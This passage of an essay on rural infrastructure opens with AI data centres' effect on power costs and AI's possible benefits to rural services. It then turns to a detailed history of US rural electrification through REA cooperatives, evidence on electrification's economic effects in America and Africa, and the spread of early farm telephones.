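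None of these results is a safe guide to the next few years. Watten and colleagues warn that supply shortages could reverse their finding, and there are already signs of shortage. Brookings reports that power supply costs in PJM, the grid region that serves 65 million people in 13 states, rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and that data centres accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase.

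Who pays also depends on how a utility sets its rates. Grant County's public utility charges data centres and other large industrial customers about 50% more than it costs to serve them, and households, farms and small businesses about 30% less, so computing companies subsidize rural residents. Average bills there have risen by about half since 2006, which is less than inflation. Power cooperatives that supply data centres have a similar choice.

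### Medicine, farm advice and schooling

Cheaper services could favour sparse places, because distance accounts for much of the cost of services there. If a round trip to the vet takes two hours for a rancher in western Kansas and 20 minutes for a pet owner in Wichita, a good answer over the phone saves the rancher six times as much travel time.

There is much less evidence that AI is benefiting rural clinics, farms and schools than there is about data centres. Choices, a magazine on farm economics, says earlier farm technology automated physical work, while generative AI reads documents, answers questions and supports decisions. This describes possible uses, but doesn't measure the effect on farmers' earnings. Smith expects AI to help rural doctors see more patients, but that is a forecast.

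Even a tool that works may not help every clinic. If software saves a doctor an hour of note-taking a day, the clinic can use that hour to see more patients only if it has a waiting list. For a clinic with empty slots, shorter days might still make it easier to recruit the next doctor. A useful trial would compare waiting times and patients' health in clinics that had adopted the software and in similar clinics that had not yet adopted it.

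Cheaper services can also take income out of a place. Suppose 100 households in Floyd each pay a local accountant $300 a year to prepare a tax return, then switch to software that costs $60. The households save $24,000, the accountant loses $30,000, and $6,000 goes to a software company elsewhere. The county comes out ahead only if she can earn more than $6,000 in the time she gets back. In Richmond, she would have far more potential clients to fill that time.

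## How loans and cooperatives brought electricity to American farms

In 1930, about 85% of urban and rural non-farm homes in America had electricity, but fewer than 10% of farms did, according to *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017). That gap was more than eight to one, compared with roughly two to one between cities and rural counties for AI today in Microsoft's figures. Yet by 1955 about 95% of farms had electricity. Private power companies connected many of them, and farmers' cooperatives connected most of the rest, with loans and a good deal of instruction from a new federal agency, the Rural Electrification Administration (REA).

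### Three customers to the mile

As with Floyd's fibre, the cost of a power line per customer is the cost per mile divided by the number of customers per mile. A 1925 trade magazine quoted by Lewis and Severnini reported 50 to 200 customers per mile in cities and about three in the country. Utilities estimated that rural lines would cost as much as $2,000 a mile, according to the Richmond Fed. At that price, the line alone would cost about $667 per customer with three customers per mile and $20 with 100.

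In 1923 the utilities' trade body, the National Electric Light Association, supervised a trial of twelve rural lines serving 359 families. The trial lost $8,000, about $22 per family, on an investment of $94,000. If that was one year's loss, another $1.86 a month from each family would have covered it. Companies took such trials as proof that serving farms was unprofitable, but judging by these figures, a moderate cut in costs could have made it profitable.

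Instead, companies passed the cost on to farmers, who usually had to pay for the extension before work began and guarantee a minimum monthly bill, according to O'Malley (1991), in *Private Utility Propaganda and the Creation of Wisconsin REA News*, a history published by the cooperatives' own trade association. Power was also expensive. MinnPost's *Power to the farmer* reports that Minnesota farms paid 10 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for lighting. At those prices, a family would use electricity for a few light bulbs and little else, so the company sold too little power to justify the line.

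An experiment near Red Wing, Minnesota, tested what would happen if farmers had plenty of electrical equipment. According to *Rural Lines—USA*, the Rural Electrification Administration's own history, ten farmhouses got practically every electrical appliance then in existence, and their owners found that farm operating costs fell as they used more power. That history describes their electricity bills rising, but the Richmond Fed says they got the power free. If it was free, the experiment showed that farmers could make good use of electricity but not that they would buy it.

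Hudson Reed, an engineer at a Philadelphia utility, told an industry convention in 1935 that only large poultry and dairy farms, about a tenth of the total, could afford electricity. He called a national programme "clearly an economic impossibility". Morris Cooke, the engineer whom President Roosevelt chose to run the REA, thought this was nonsense. He said that in the Mississippi Valley, seven farms had a car and four had a telephone for every one that had electricity.

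A few groups of farmers had already built their own lines. In Nebraska in the early 1920s, ten farms built a six-mile line for $6,000, according to NRECA's *Flashbacks Rural Electrification Before REA*. That was $1,000 a mile, half of what the utilities said it would cost. But each farm had to pay $600 up front, and few farmers had that much cash even before the Depression.

### Why the companies turned the money down

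Cooke expected power companies, not cooperatives, to do 90% of the work, partly because he thought the job was too complicated for rural people, according to NRECA's *Then Now Bias Against Rural America Hampered Electrification*. The REA opened in May 1935 with $100 million, and a committee of utilities soon proposed that the committee's own members take all of it. In its letter, the committee argued that rates were not the obstacle and that farmers mainly needed help paying for wiring and appliances. It also said that very few farms needing electricity for major operations were without it, although 89% of farms had no connection at the time.

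Cooke turned the proposal down, saying he had to save money for the many sound projects already pending, a large share of them from public bodies and farm cooperatives. He also rejected the few applications from individual companies because their proposed rates were too high. Wisconsin Power & Light asked for $260,000 to build 200 miles of line to 642 customers, which O'Malley writes that Cooke saw as a plan to run short extensions to profitable homes. The proposed lines would have served 3.2 customers per mile, the same density as the cooperative projects the REA later financed. But the company asked for $1,300 a mile, compared with $920 for a typical cooperative.

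The companies had reasons to stay out. The REA insisted on low rates, and many utilities believed they would lose money on those terms (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013, *Flip the Switch*). N. M. Argabrite, a company executive, wrote in 1940 that he had no right to spend other people's funds on lines that had "no business to be built". That was a reasonable position from his shareholders' point of view.

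Cities were not much help either. State laws often stopped municipal power systems from building far beyond the city limits, as Asterisk's *How Co-ops Electrified America* describes, so the job fell to farmers. The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 required the agency to give preference to public bodies and non-profit groups, and about 90% of the agency's money went to cooperatives.

### How a cooperative got its loan

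A project usually began with a meeting. In one western state in 1939, ten men placed an advertisement in the county paper, and so many people came to the courthouse that the meeting moved to the local auditorium. An REA representative told them to sign up members at $5 each. If they could find three members for every mile of line, the agency would probably lend.

The $5 membership fee was a lot of money in 1939, and an organiser in South Carolina sometimes took $2 in cash and a note for the other $3. Some cooperatives grew quickly. One in Meeker County, Minnesota, signed up nearly 700 farmers within 27 days of incorporating in 1935. It received a $450,000 loan the following February and switched on its first lines that November.

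The group had to incorporate under state law, elect a board and hire a lawyer and an engineer. Directors served without pay, according to *Electricity for the Farm through REA*, a 1941 Rural Electrification Administration pamphlet. The lines secured the loan, so a member whose cooperative failed would lose only the $5.

The ten organisers then planned the route at a kitchen table, using county road maps. They marked the homes of people who had signed up and drew lines past as many as possible, then went out in pairs to persuade the farmers in between. Each farmer who joined along a planned route lowered the cost for everyone else, because the line would pass his house whether he joined or not.

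Cooperatives also needed permission to run lines across people's land. The REA would not let them spend loan money on buying it from their members, so volunteers asked for it free, and by 1941 they had collected more than a million signed agreements. One landowner had refused repeatedly when an REA engineer found him with a swollen jaw. The engineer drove him to the dentist, waited while the tooth was pulled and took him home. The landowner then signed, and the lines went through the next day.

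Most cooperatives bought their electricity wholesale rather than generating it. The REA refused to lend if the price was too high for the project to cover its costs, and it sought a rate of about one cent per kilowatt-hour. In the year to June 1940, its borrowers bought over 400 million kilowatt-hours for about $4.5 million, or 1.1 cents each. Just over half came from private utilities, which were thus earning money from the farms they had declined to connect. Where nobody offered an acceptable price, the REA could lend for a generating plant, but by early 1941 only 3% of its money had gone to such plants.

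The cooperative borrowed the whole cost of construction for 25 years. The interest rate followed the government's long-term borrowing rate and was between 2.69% and 3%, compared with 6% on most similar loans. Private contractors then bid for the work. The agency also lent money for house wiring, which cost about $70 a farm, or $55 if neighbours arranged it as a group.

### Laws, poles and bookkeeping

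Most states had no law forbidding electric cooperatives or providing for them. In 1937 the agency's lawyers drafted a model act for state legislatures to adopt, and 23 states had passed it by 1940. It exempted cooperatives from regulation by state utility commissions, on the reasoning that customers who own a company do not need protection from it.

The REA's staff grew from 99 in 1935 to 788 in 1939. They reviewed construction plans, helped audit the accounts, wrote standard contracts for buying power, and ran correspondence courses in accounting. A cooperative could not appoint a manager without the agency's approval. The cooperatives were legally independent, but this close supervision was probably necessary because hardly any of the people running them had built or managed anything electrical.

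REA engineers also redesigned rural lines, which companies had been building almost as heavily as lines in town. They used stronger wire that could span longer distances, which cut the number of poles from about 30 a mile to 18. They dropped the crossarm from ordinary lines and standardised the hardware. Contractors sent specialised crews along the route in turn, one to dig holes, the next to set poles and another to string wire. These changes brought the cost down from $2,000 a mile to $850 by 1938.

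Some feared that the cheaper, lighter lines the REA financed would not survive a winter. In the winter of 1938, an ice storm in eastern Iowa brought down more than 5,000 telephone poles but snapped only one pole on REA-financed lines. Another 17 miles of REA-financed poles fell over whole, and crews stood them up again. The comparison is rough, because there may have been far more telephone poles in the storm's path, but it was evidence that the lighter lines could survive.

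The agency worked to persuade farmers to use electricity once they had it. Its officials called this "load building", according to Technology's Stories' *Meet Mr. Kilowatt*, and a travelling tent show demonstrated milking machines, chick brooders and electric cooking in 20 states. The agency did this partly because a cooperative whose members only lit a few bulbs could not repay its loan. Within a year of one project's start, 84% of its members had bought an electric iron and a radio, but only 20% had a refrigerator and 16% an electric water pump.

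### Spite lines and scare stories

Once cooperatives began to form, some power companies that had stayed out of the countryside started building lines there. Federal loans could not pay for lines in territory that a company already served. A company could therefore build a line through the middle of a planned cooperative's area, connect the better-off farms, and leave the remaining ones too scattered to support a project. Farmers called these "spite lines".

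Harry Slattery, who ran the REA from 1939, said that in the agency's first five years 192 cooperatives had lost 15,000 miles of line and 40,000 customers in this way, and that eight had collapsed. He said spite lines had left 100,000 people without power. Slattery was fighting the companies at the time, so his totals may be too high. Losing 40,000 customers was a serious nuisance but no worse, since REA-financed systems had 691,000 customers by February 1941.

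Companies also tried to scare farmers away from the cooperatives. Their representatives asked loaded questions at organising meetings about what would happen if the cooperative defaulted, and canvassers told farmers that joining amounted to mortgaging their land. Kitchens and Fishback write that these tactics delayed some cooperatives and prevented others. Some farmers were already wary because many dairy and other farm cooperatives had failed in the 1920s.

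### What the loan was worth

Kitchens and Fishback describe a typical project as a $230,000 loan for 250 miles of line and about 800 customers, three-quarters of them farms. That works out at

$230,000 ÷ 800 = $287.50 per customer

The monthly payment on a loan of *P* dollars at a monthly interest rate *r* over *n* months is

*P* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

At 3% a year over 25 years, the cooperative paid $1,090.69 a month, or $13,088 a year, which came to $16.36 a year per customer. At 6% it would have paid about $1,482 a month, or $22.23 a year per customer. The lower rate saved each customer about 49 cents a month.

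Suppose a private lender would have charged 6%. At that rate, 300 payments of $1,090.69 were worth about $169,300 when the loan was made. The government lent $230,000 in return for them, so the subsidy was about $60,700, or 26% of the loan. Kitchens and Fishback do the same calculation with 5%, the rate on farm mortgages at the time, and get 18.9%. Neither figure includes the free legal and engineering help.

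Cheaper design saved more than cheap money did. The table gives the yearly repayment per customer on the same 250 miles and 800 customers.

| Construction cost per mile | Loan at 6% | Loan at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $48 | $36 |
| $850 | $21 | $15 |

Halving the interest rate on the expensive line saves about $13 a year, while building the cheap line at the full rate saves about $28. The $2,000 starting point came from the utilities, which may have exaggerated. But even with their minimum estimate, which Asterisk gives as $1,356 a mile, better design saves $12 a year at the 6% rate, compared with $9 from a lower interest rate.

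The loan also spread the cost over 25 years, a benefit the table does not show. The Nebraska farmers who built their own line each had to raise $600 before they got electricity, while a member of an REA cooperative paid $5 and then a monthly bill.

Kitchens and Fishback report that wholesale power made up about 75% of borrowers' payments, which would mean the loan terms mattered little. That share looks too high. Cooperatives spent $4.5 million on power in the year to June 1940, or roughly $10 for each of their several hundred thousand customers, which is less than the $16 repayment. The 75% may be a share of running costs alone.

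### A clean record and the farms it left out

Borrowers repaid very reliably. At the end of 1942, 0.7% were behind on principal and 3% on interest, while more than half were ahead of schedule. By 1960, fewer than 1% of loans were more than 30 days late. By contrast, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, which refinanced town mortgages in the same years, foreclosed on a fifth of its loans.

Part of the explanation is that the REA chose borrowers who could pay, which meant places near existing lines and power stations, where electricity was cheaper to deliver. Counties further from the grid in 1935 received less money per farm. Kitchens and Fishback call delivery cost the dominant factor in the agency's decisions, but distances to the nearest power station and transmission line together explain only 3.3% of the variation in lending between counties. Other factors clearly mattered too, perhaps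 including how energetic the local organisers were.

Within a project's area, farms too far from the main line also had to wait. One Georgia farmer learned that his $5 was not enough and that an extension to his house would cost $165. He moved the house instead, rolling it across the fields to the line for $50, and came back a week later with the same $5.

A mile of line built for $850 with a 3% loan cost about $48 a year to repay. Three farms could share that at $16 each, but a lone farm would have owed $4 a month before using any electricity. By comparison, one farmer's entire monthly bill was about $5. The REA aimed from the start to cover whole areas, so that stretches of line with many customers could help pay for those with few, but it also had to get its money back.

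The most thinly settled places therefore got power last. When the Second World War ended, 2.5 million farm families still had no electricity, most of them in sparsely populated areas. Congress had eased the loan terms in 1944, setting a flat 2% interest rate and allowing up to 35 years to repay. On the typical $230,000 project, these terms lower the yearly repayment per customer from $16.36 to about $11.40. Measured against the same 5% and 6% private rates as before, they raise the subsidy to between 34% and 42% of the loan. Lines did not reach many farms in the Dakotas and ranches in Montana until the late 1940s. Lewis and Severnini calculate that connecting farms was worth the cost even at fewer than three to the mile, so some of these families probably should have been connected sooner.

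### Whether the companies would have come anyway

Richard Hirsh, a historian at Virginia Tech, argues in *Powering American Farms* (2022) that the usual story gives the government too much credit. Private utilities spent the 1920s studying farm electrification with universities and farm groups, and he says they laid the foundation that the REA built on. Private firms also connected more farms than the REA did until 1950, according to Woodslane's summary of the book.

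The REA's own figures support this. The share of American farms with power rose from 11% in 1935 to nearly a third by February 1941, an increase of well over a million farms. If three-quarters of the 691,000 customers on REA-financed systems were farms, those systems accounted for about 520,000 of the increase. Power companies must have connected most of the rest.

But the companies built many of their new lines in reaction to the REA. The agency claimed in 1941 to have pushed utilities into areas they had neglected, and Judson King, a supporter of public power, wrote in 1944 that executives "suddenly began doing what they had declared was impossible". Politics was also a major reason for the companies' research in the 1920s. Cater (2023), reviewing *Powering American Farms*, notes that Hirsh himself says utilities became interested in farms mainly because they feared the movement for public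 power. Cater also thinks Hirsh too often takes the utilities' own promoters at their word.

The earlier trend also doesn't show how quickly the companies would have electrified farms on their own. The share of farms with electricity rose from 3.2% in 1925 to about 10% in 1930. It would have reached 90% by about 1940 if it had kept tripling every five years, but not until about 1989 if it had kept rising by the same number of percentage points each time. In fact it hardly moved between 1930 and 1935, when the Depression cut farm incomes and wrecked several utility holding companies.

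Without the REA, companies would probably have reached the better farming districts within a decade or so of when those districts actually got power. Company progress already varied widely by state. Around 1935, 47.5% of farms in Washington had electricity but only 5.5% in Montana, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. For places like Montana, the best evidence of the companies' plans is their spokesmen's statement to Cooke in 1935 that most farms without power did not need it. This evidence suggests that the REA brought power to ordinary farms years earlier than companies would have, and to remote farms perhaps decades earlier.

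### What it cost taxpayers

In its first decade, the programme cost the government little. The REA lent at roughly the rate the Treasury paid to borrow, and borrowers repaid nearly all the money. The subsidy of 18% to 26% was mostly the extra interest a private lender would have charged for the risk of default. Farmers therefore saved between $41 million and $59 million on the $227 million lent in the first five years, but taxpayers spent far less, mainly on the agency's staff. Critics added that cooperatives escaped federal taxes that private utilities paid, which the subsidy figure does not include.

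The flat 2% rate set in 1944 no longer followed the government's own cost of borrowing. It lasted until the end of 1972, and more than 3,000 people wrote to complain when the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced a move to 5%. Direct loans today carry the Treasury rate, according to USDA.

Much larger losses came from power stations. From the late 1970s, the agency made or guaranteed very large loans to cooperatives that generated electricity. One had a share in a nuclear plant whose projected cost rose from $430 million in 1976 to $3.9 billion by 1987, according to *Rural Utilities Service* (Calbom, 1998), testimony from Congress's auditors. The government forgave $982 million of that cooperative's debt. It wrote off about $1.5 billion in less than two years, and 13 struggling borrowers owed another $10.5 billion. These borrowers' projects depended on rising demand or nuclear construction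 and were much riskier than the 1930s farm lines, so their failures are not evidence against those lines.

Roosevelt told reporters in April 1935 that the agency would probably last only a year. Its successor committed over $24 billion to electric projects in fiscal 2025, according to NRECA's *PowerXchange RUS Expects Another Very Big Year for Rural Electrification Program*.

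## What electricity did for the places it reached

Electricity came first to the farms that were cheapest to serve, often in districts that were doing well anyway, so comparing farms with and without power would exaggerate its effects. Two teams of economists have tried to correct for this in the United States, and both found large benefits. Researchers studying recent programmes in Africa have mostly found small ones, and the main reason seems to be that many newly connected households use very little power.

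### Farm output in the 1930s

Kitchens and Fishback studied 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people in the regions where the REA was most active. They tested whether counties where the agency had lent more per farm by mid-1939 did better over the decade. To remove the influence of anything that stayed the same, such as climate, they compared each county with its own past. They also adjusted for economic conditions in 1930, other New Deal aid, and distance from existing power stations and transmission lines, because the REA preferred to lend near the grid.

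A test of the method applied the same comparison to the 1920s, before the REA existed. If the counties that later received loans had already been growing faster than the others, the comparison would have shown an effect in that decade. With the adjustments in place, it showed none.

In counties that received loans, the average loan was $77 per farm, in 1967 dollars. The table shows how those counties changed and the difference the researchers attribute to a loan of that size.

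| | Change over the 1930s in counties with loans | Estimated effect of the average loan |
|---|---|---|
| Farm output per farm | −5% | +5% |
| Crop output per farm | +14% | +5% |
| Value of land and buildings per acre | −17% | +5% |
| Farm machinery per farm | −2% | +4% |
| Infant mortality rate | −25% | −4% |
| Retail sales per person | −35% | +3% |
| Number of factories | −31% | +4% |

Most of these comparisons start in 1929 or 1930 and end before the economy had recovered from the Depression, so the loans mainly softened a decline. Without them, output per farm would have fallen by about 10% instead of 5%. The value of crops per farm, however, rose in counties with loans, and the loans account for about a third of the rise.

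Outside farming, the effects were small compared with the damage the Depression had done. The loans raised retail sales by 3%, but shops had lost a third of their trade. The loans also lowered retail workers' annual pay by about 4%, and the researchers found no clear effect on population or factory wages.

The farm gains look too large for the number of farms the loans could have reached. In late-1930s money, $77 was about $32. The typical project cost $287.50 per customer, and three-quarters of customers were farms, so the loans would have connected roughly one farm in twelve. If only those farms benefited, each would have had to raise its output by more than half to lift the county average by 5%. Pumps and better-lit henhouses are unlikely to have done that within two or three years. The loans may have prompted power companies to connect other farms nearby, or they may have gone to counties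 that were already recovering faster from the Depression. The test on the 1920s cannot rule out the second explanation. The loans probably did help farming, but by less than the estimates in the table.

### Living closer to a power plant

Lewis and Severnini followed 2,162 rural counties and measured their access to electricity by distance to the nearest large power plant. More than 600 large plants opened between 1930 and 1960. Companies built them mostly to supply cities and put them near coal, cooling water or a suitable stretch of river. A typical plant could generate about ten times as much power as all the rural customers around it could use, so the companies had little reason to consider farmers when choosing sites. But once a plant opened, the farms near it were cheaper to serve.

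The researchers then compared changes in counties that came closer to a plant with changes in other counties in the same state. Farm employment and land values rose in the counties that came closer. Total population and pay hardly changed, and a loss of factory jobs roughly offset the gain in farm jobs.

Researchers used land prices to estimate what electricity was worth. If electricity makes a county a better place to farm or live, people will pay more for land there. Wages help distinguish better farming from better living conditions. Better farming alone should raise wages, while more comfortable homes alone should lower them, because people will accept less pay to live there. Land prices rose and wages stayed about the same, which suggests that both farms and homes improved.

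The calculation starts from two small effects. Coming ten miles closer to a plant raised the share of farms with electricity by 0.34 percentage points and land values by 0.45%. The average county had 306,245 acres of farmland, worth $11.35 an acre each year in 1990 dollars. The yearly value of going from no electrified farms to all of them was therefore

(0.45 ÷ 0.34) × $11.35 × 306,245 ≈ $4.6 million per county

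This is about $2,400 per farm, or 24% of a typical farm's annual income. The researchers attribute 60% of it to better homes and the rest to better farming.

Scaling up from a third of a percentage point to a hundred magnifies any error. In Lewis and Severnini's draft of February 2017, ten months earlier, the total was 41% of income, including 21% for the home alone. The later version's figure for the home is about 14%. In the earlier draft, the effect on land values ranged from 0.3% to 0.9% per ten miles, depending on which power plants the researchers counted.

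The case for building the lines does not depend on the exact size of the gain. Under the REA, a mile of line cost less than $7,200 in 1990 dollars. Three farms that each gained $2,400 a year would have covered that in one year. If the true gain was only a quarter as large, they would have needed four years, and a lone farm at the end of a mile of line would have needed twelve. House wiring and appliances would add to the cost. The researchers' minimum density for a worthwhile line rose from under three farms per mile in the earlier draft to under four in the later version.

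By these figures, each further year without power cost the 2.5 million farm families still waiting when the Second World War ended roughly $6 billion in total, or $1.5 billion on the more cautious estimate.

### Counties that got power early

Counties that waited longer for electricity fell further behind after 1960, even though nearly every farm had it by then. Lewis and Severnini studied counties that came much closer to a power plant between 1930 and 1960, comparing those where most of the change happened before 1940 with those where it happened later. The two groups had followed similar paths before 1930. By 2000, the early counties had 15% more people and 18% more jobs than similar late ones, with the extra jobs mainly in shops, services and construction. Their February draft put the population gap at about 4% in 1960 and 16% in 2000.

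Rural electrification may have influenced where suburbs grew. People leaving the cities could move to a county that already had modern houses or to one that did not yet have them. Once some people had moved to a county, shops and builders followed, and the county attracted more people. By the time the late counties had electricity too, the early ones had a lead that depended little on it.

It is less clear whether remote counties also gained. In the February 2017 draft, counties within 60 miles of a metropolitan area that got power early had about 38% more people by 2000 than those that got it late. Beyond 60 miles the difference was about 7%, too small to distinguish from chance. In the December version, population and jobs grew by similar amounts near cities and far from them, but for different reasons. Suburbs displaced farms near cities, while farming did better in remote counties, where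 farm revenue per worker by 2000 was 15% higher if power had come early. Lewis and Severnini kept this account in their 2020 article.

The later version adjusts for the size and make-up of the nearest city, which may be why the result changed. It is better evidence than the draft, but its result is still uncertain because it changed so much in ten months. It also excludes the most isolated places, 239 counties that were more than 200 miles from a power plant in 1930.

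The early counties gained partly at the late counties' expense. If 1,000 families who would otherwise have split evenly between two counties all chose the one with power, the counties would differ by 1,000 families, but the country as a whole would have gained none. A county left waiting still suffers a real loss. Electricity that comes 15 years late gives its residents lights and washing machines, but it may not bring back the people and businesses that settled elsewhere.

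### Lines that few people use

Rwanda has carried out one of the world's largest recent electricity grid expansions, raising the share of households with power from 6% in 2009 to 54% in 2023. In *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues followed 41 rural communities that the grid had reached up to ten years earlier. In 2022 they interviewed 820 households within 50 metres of a power line and asked community leaders about everyone else. They also had purchase records for 147,074 rural households across the country.

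Only 51% of households in the 41 communities had a connection. Distance explains much of this, since the lines tend to follow the main road and miss houses further up the hills. But even within 50 metres of a line, where a connection cost $93, only 82% of households had one. That figure had hardly changed since 2015, so the families who could not afford a connection at first do not seem to have saved up for one later.

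Those who did connect used very little power. The median was 4 kilowatt-hours a month, about enough to run three small LED bulbs for five hours every evening, and the average was 8.1. Nearly all had electric lights and most charged a phone, but only 23% owned any appliance other than a lamp, a phone or a radio, and only 4.5% used one to earn money. Only 9% of the tailors had an electric sewing machine. In the purchase records, use peaked in the first years after connection and then tapered off, the opposite of what planners usually assume. Blackouts are infrequent in rural Rwanda, so unreliable supply does not explain it.

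Masselus and colleagues did not compare these communities with similar ones that had no grid, so they could not directly measure electricity's effect on incomes. They infer from how little electricity people used that it did little for economic development, which seems reasonable. Rural Rwanda is also fairly densely populated, and lines in emptier countries would pass fewer homes. They cite even lower connection rates elsewhere: 38% in Tanzanian villages up to four years after the grid arrived, despite large subsidies, and 8% to 10% in Burkina Faso after three years.

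A randomised trial in Kenya gives stronger evidence about what a connection does. In *Experimental Evidence on the Demand for and Costs of Rural Electrification*, Wolfram, Lee and Miguel (2015) describe how they randomly chose communities around existing transformers and offered households there subsidised connections to the national grid. The size of the subsidy differed between communities. Because chance decided who got an offer, later differences between communities should be due to the offer and not to wealth or ambition.

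In *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) found that demand for connections fell sharply as the price rose. Households that connected used very little electricity, and they found no meaningful effects on economic or other outcomes in the medium run. Connecting many neighbours at once made each connection much cheaper, as it did for American cooperatives. Construction was still expensive, according to the researchers' 2017 summary for policymakers, *The economics of rural electrification*.

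India's national electrification programme, which ran from 2005 to 2014, raised electricity consumption but had no major effect on economic growth, according to Auth, in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact*. The economists Fiona Burlig and Louis Preonas studied the programme. Most other researchers who have looked at longer periods, working in the United States, Asia and Latin America, found large effects, according to Masselus and colleagues.

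### Why American farms gained more

Auth attributes the difference to time, since the first results from Kenya covered only 5 to 15 months after connection, whereas the American data run for 70 years. Some Indian evidence supports this. Economics and Poverty's *Long-term gains from electrification* describes a 17-year study of rural India by Martin Ravallion and three colleagues. They found significant gains in spending among households that acquired electricity, and neighbours without it seemed to benefit too. *Are the Benefits of Electrification Realized Only in the Long Run?* (Nag and Stern, 2023) tested the idea by comparing rural Indian households that had had electricity for up to seven years with others that had had it for seven to 17. It is among the longer-run studies that found large effects.

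But time cannot be the whole explanation. If Kitchens and Fishback are even roughly right, American farms gained within five years, while rural Rwandans were using no more electricity after ten years than at the start. Long-run studies also rarely have a randomised comparison, so some of the gains they attribute to electricity may come from whatever made a place likely to get it early.

Income probably matters more. If $2,400 was 24% of a typical American farm's income, the farm's income was about $10,000 in 1990 dollars. In Rwanda, the average connected household spends 720 francs a month on electricity, which is 2% of the median household's total spending. The median household therefore spends about 36,000 francs a month, and the $93 connection fee equals about a month and a half of that spending. A refrigerator would cost far more. Cheaper power alone would make little difference, since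 a price cut of nearly half in Rwanda raised consumption among the smallest users by only slightly more than 10%.

American farmers could also get loans for approved appliances from the Electric Home and Farm Authority, which the Roosevelt administration set up in 1934. A typical buyer put down 15% and repaid the rest over 30 months, and for most borrowers the payments were less than 5% of monthly income. Between 1934 and 1937, another new agency, the Federal Housing Administration, insured about 1.45 million loans for home improvements, and borrowers spent two-fifths of the money on equipment. Lewis and Severnini suggest that a lack of such credit may explain the smaller gains in poor countries today. In a review of the research, *Electrification and development*, Chakravorty and Pelli (2021) also list limited credit among the reasons why benefits vary between households.

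The Red Wing experiment in Minnesota shows how much appliances mattered. The eight farms in Lewis and Severnini's records got free equipment but paid for their power, at $6.90 a month plus 3 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. They used 50% more electricity than the organisers had predicted and well over the national average of 35 kilowatt-hours a month. That 1920s average was more than four times what a connected household in rural Rwanda uses now.

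Households also need something profitable to do with the power. In northwestern India, electrification led to economic development only in communities where the price of local farm products had jumped at the same time, according to research that Masselus and colleagues cite. American farmers already had milk to cool, chickens to keep warm, and customers for both. *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2020) reports that households willing to pay more for a connection may gain more from it than those who would connect only if it were free. REA cooperatives signed up paying members before they built, so they may have reached mostly households willing to pay more. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram conclude that access should come with other help that lets people do more with electricity.

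Part of the disagreement is about what to count as a benefit. An electric washing machine saved an American household about nine hours a week, and a pump saved it from walking a mile a day for water. Yet the total time Americans spent on housework stayed about the same, because families put the saved hours into other work at home, including looking after their children, whose health improved. None of this shows up in wages, so a researcher who looked only at income would have missed most of the gain that Lewis and Severnini found through land prices.

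Rwanda's programme looks better if home comforts are counted, since families there have replaced kerosene lamps with electric light, and an earlier study found benefits for studying and household chores. Counting these comforts does not remove the gap, because the Kenya trial also measured benefits other than income and found none of any size. The low demand in Kenya is harder to interpret, because families that turn down a connection may not want one, or may want one badly but be unable to afford it.

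Masselus and colleagues think the results make new rural lines in Africa hard to justify economically, and suggest that fairness may be a better argument for building them. Many Africans regard electricity as a right, and if it is one, low use is no reason to withhold it. But the researchers also point out that home solar panels could cover most of what the Rwandan households currently use. Solar would be much cheaper than a line, though it would limit what those households could do with electricity if they became richer.

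## How the telephone reached rural homes and how universal service is paid for

Telephones reached American farms long before electricity did. In 1920, 38.7% of farms had a telephone, according to USDA farm census figures, while only 3.2% had electricity five years later. Farms were also ahead of American households as a whole. *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997) puts the rate for all households at 30% in 1920, and a Census Bureau series puts it at 35%. Farms lost that lead over the next thirty years, and nearly all the public money for rural telephones came afterward.

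### Lines that farmers built

Early farm telephones needed so little power that they ran on batteries in the house, and the owner turned a crank to ring the neighbours. One iron wire could carry the call, with the ground completing the circuit, and some farmers used the top strand of a barbed-wire fence. Several households shared each line and listened for their own pattern of long and short rings. None of this required a power station or an engineer, so neighbours could build a line together.

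An Indiana resident quoted by Indiana Public Media remembered a father and his neighbours forming their own company and cutting the poles. Some of these systems linked only two households. Others worked almost like radio stations. Cassier's Magazine (1907) describes lines on which the operator rang everybody at about seven in the evening and gave the exact time, the weather forecast, the day's news and the prices of oats, wheat and eggs. On some evenings, musical neighbours played for the whole line.

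### Two telephone companies in one town

Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Until then the Bell company had a monopoly and served mainly businesses in cities. The telecommunications historian Mueller counts 1,369 of the larger telephone exchanges in January 1893, and Bell owned all but 18 of them. By 1907 there were 10,289, and independent companies owned more than half. Bell's total had more than tripled, because it had to follow its rivals into smaller places.

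The rival companies usually refused to connect their networks, so a customer of one could not call a customer of the other, and many people had to pay for two telephones. In Louisville, Kentucky, in 1910, about 31% of business customers subscribed to both companies, but fewer than 10% of residential customers did.

Mueller argues that this refusal spread the telephone faster. If a farmer joined the independent network, every shopkeeper who wanted his business had a reason to join it too, because Bell could not connect them to him. Each company therefore had a strong motive to sign up farms and small towns before its rival did, even where the lines themselves earned little. If the networks had been connected, a company could have left the farmer to its rival and its own customers could still have called him.

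Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, Bell's parent company, began using the slogan "one system, one policy, universal service" in 1907, at the height of this contest. Mueller shows that Vail meant a single network on which every subscriber could call every other, not today's commitment to affordable service for everyone. Vail was arguing for ending competition and letting regulators supervise a monopoly, not for subsidies.

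Many customers agreed with him, since paying for two telephones was a nuisance. In Kentucky, 63% of voters backed a constitutional amendment in 1917 to let competing telephone companies merge. Regulators also kept new companies out. When one applied to serve the village of New Washington, Ohio, at lower rates and with the village government's support, the state commission turned it down. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which cleared the way for the remaining mergers. Mueller found that mergers did not lower prices. Bell wanted them partly to raise its rates.

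### How much credit competition deserves

By 1920 practically every American community had a telephone exchange or line, and the United States had more telephones per person than western Europe had in 1961. Mueller concludes that competition came first and government policy followed. He adds that Sweden, the only European country with much competition between telephone companies, also had the most telephones in Europe.

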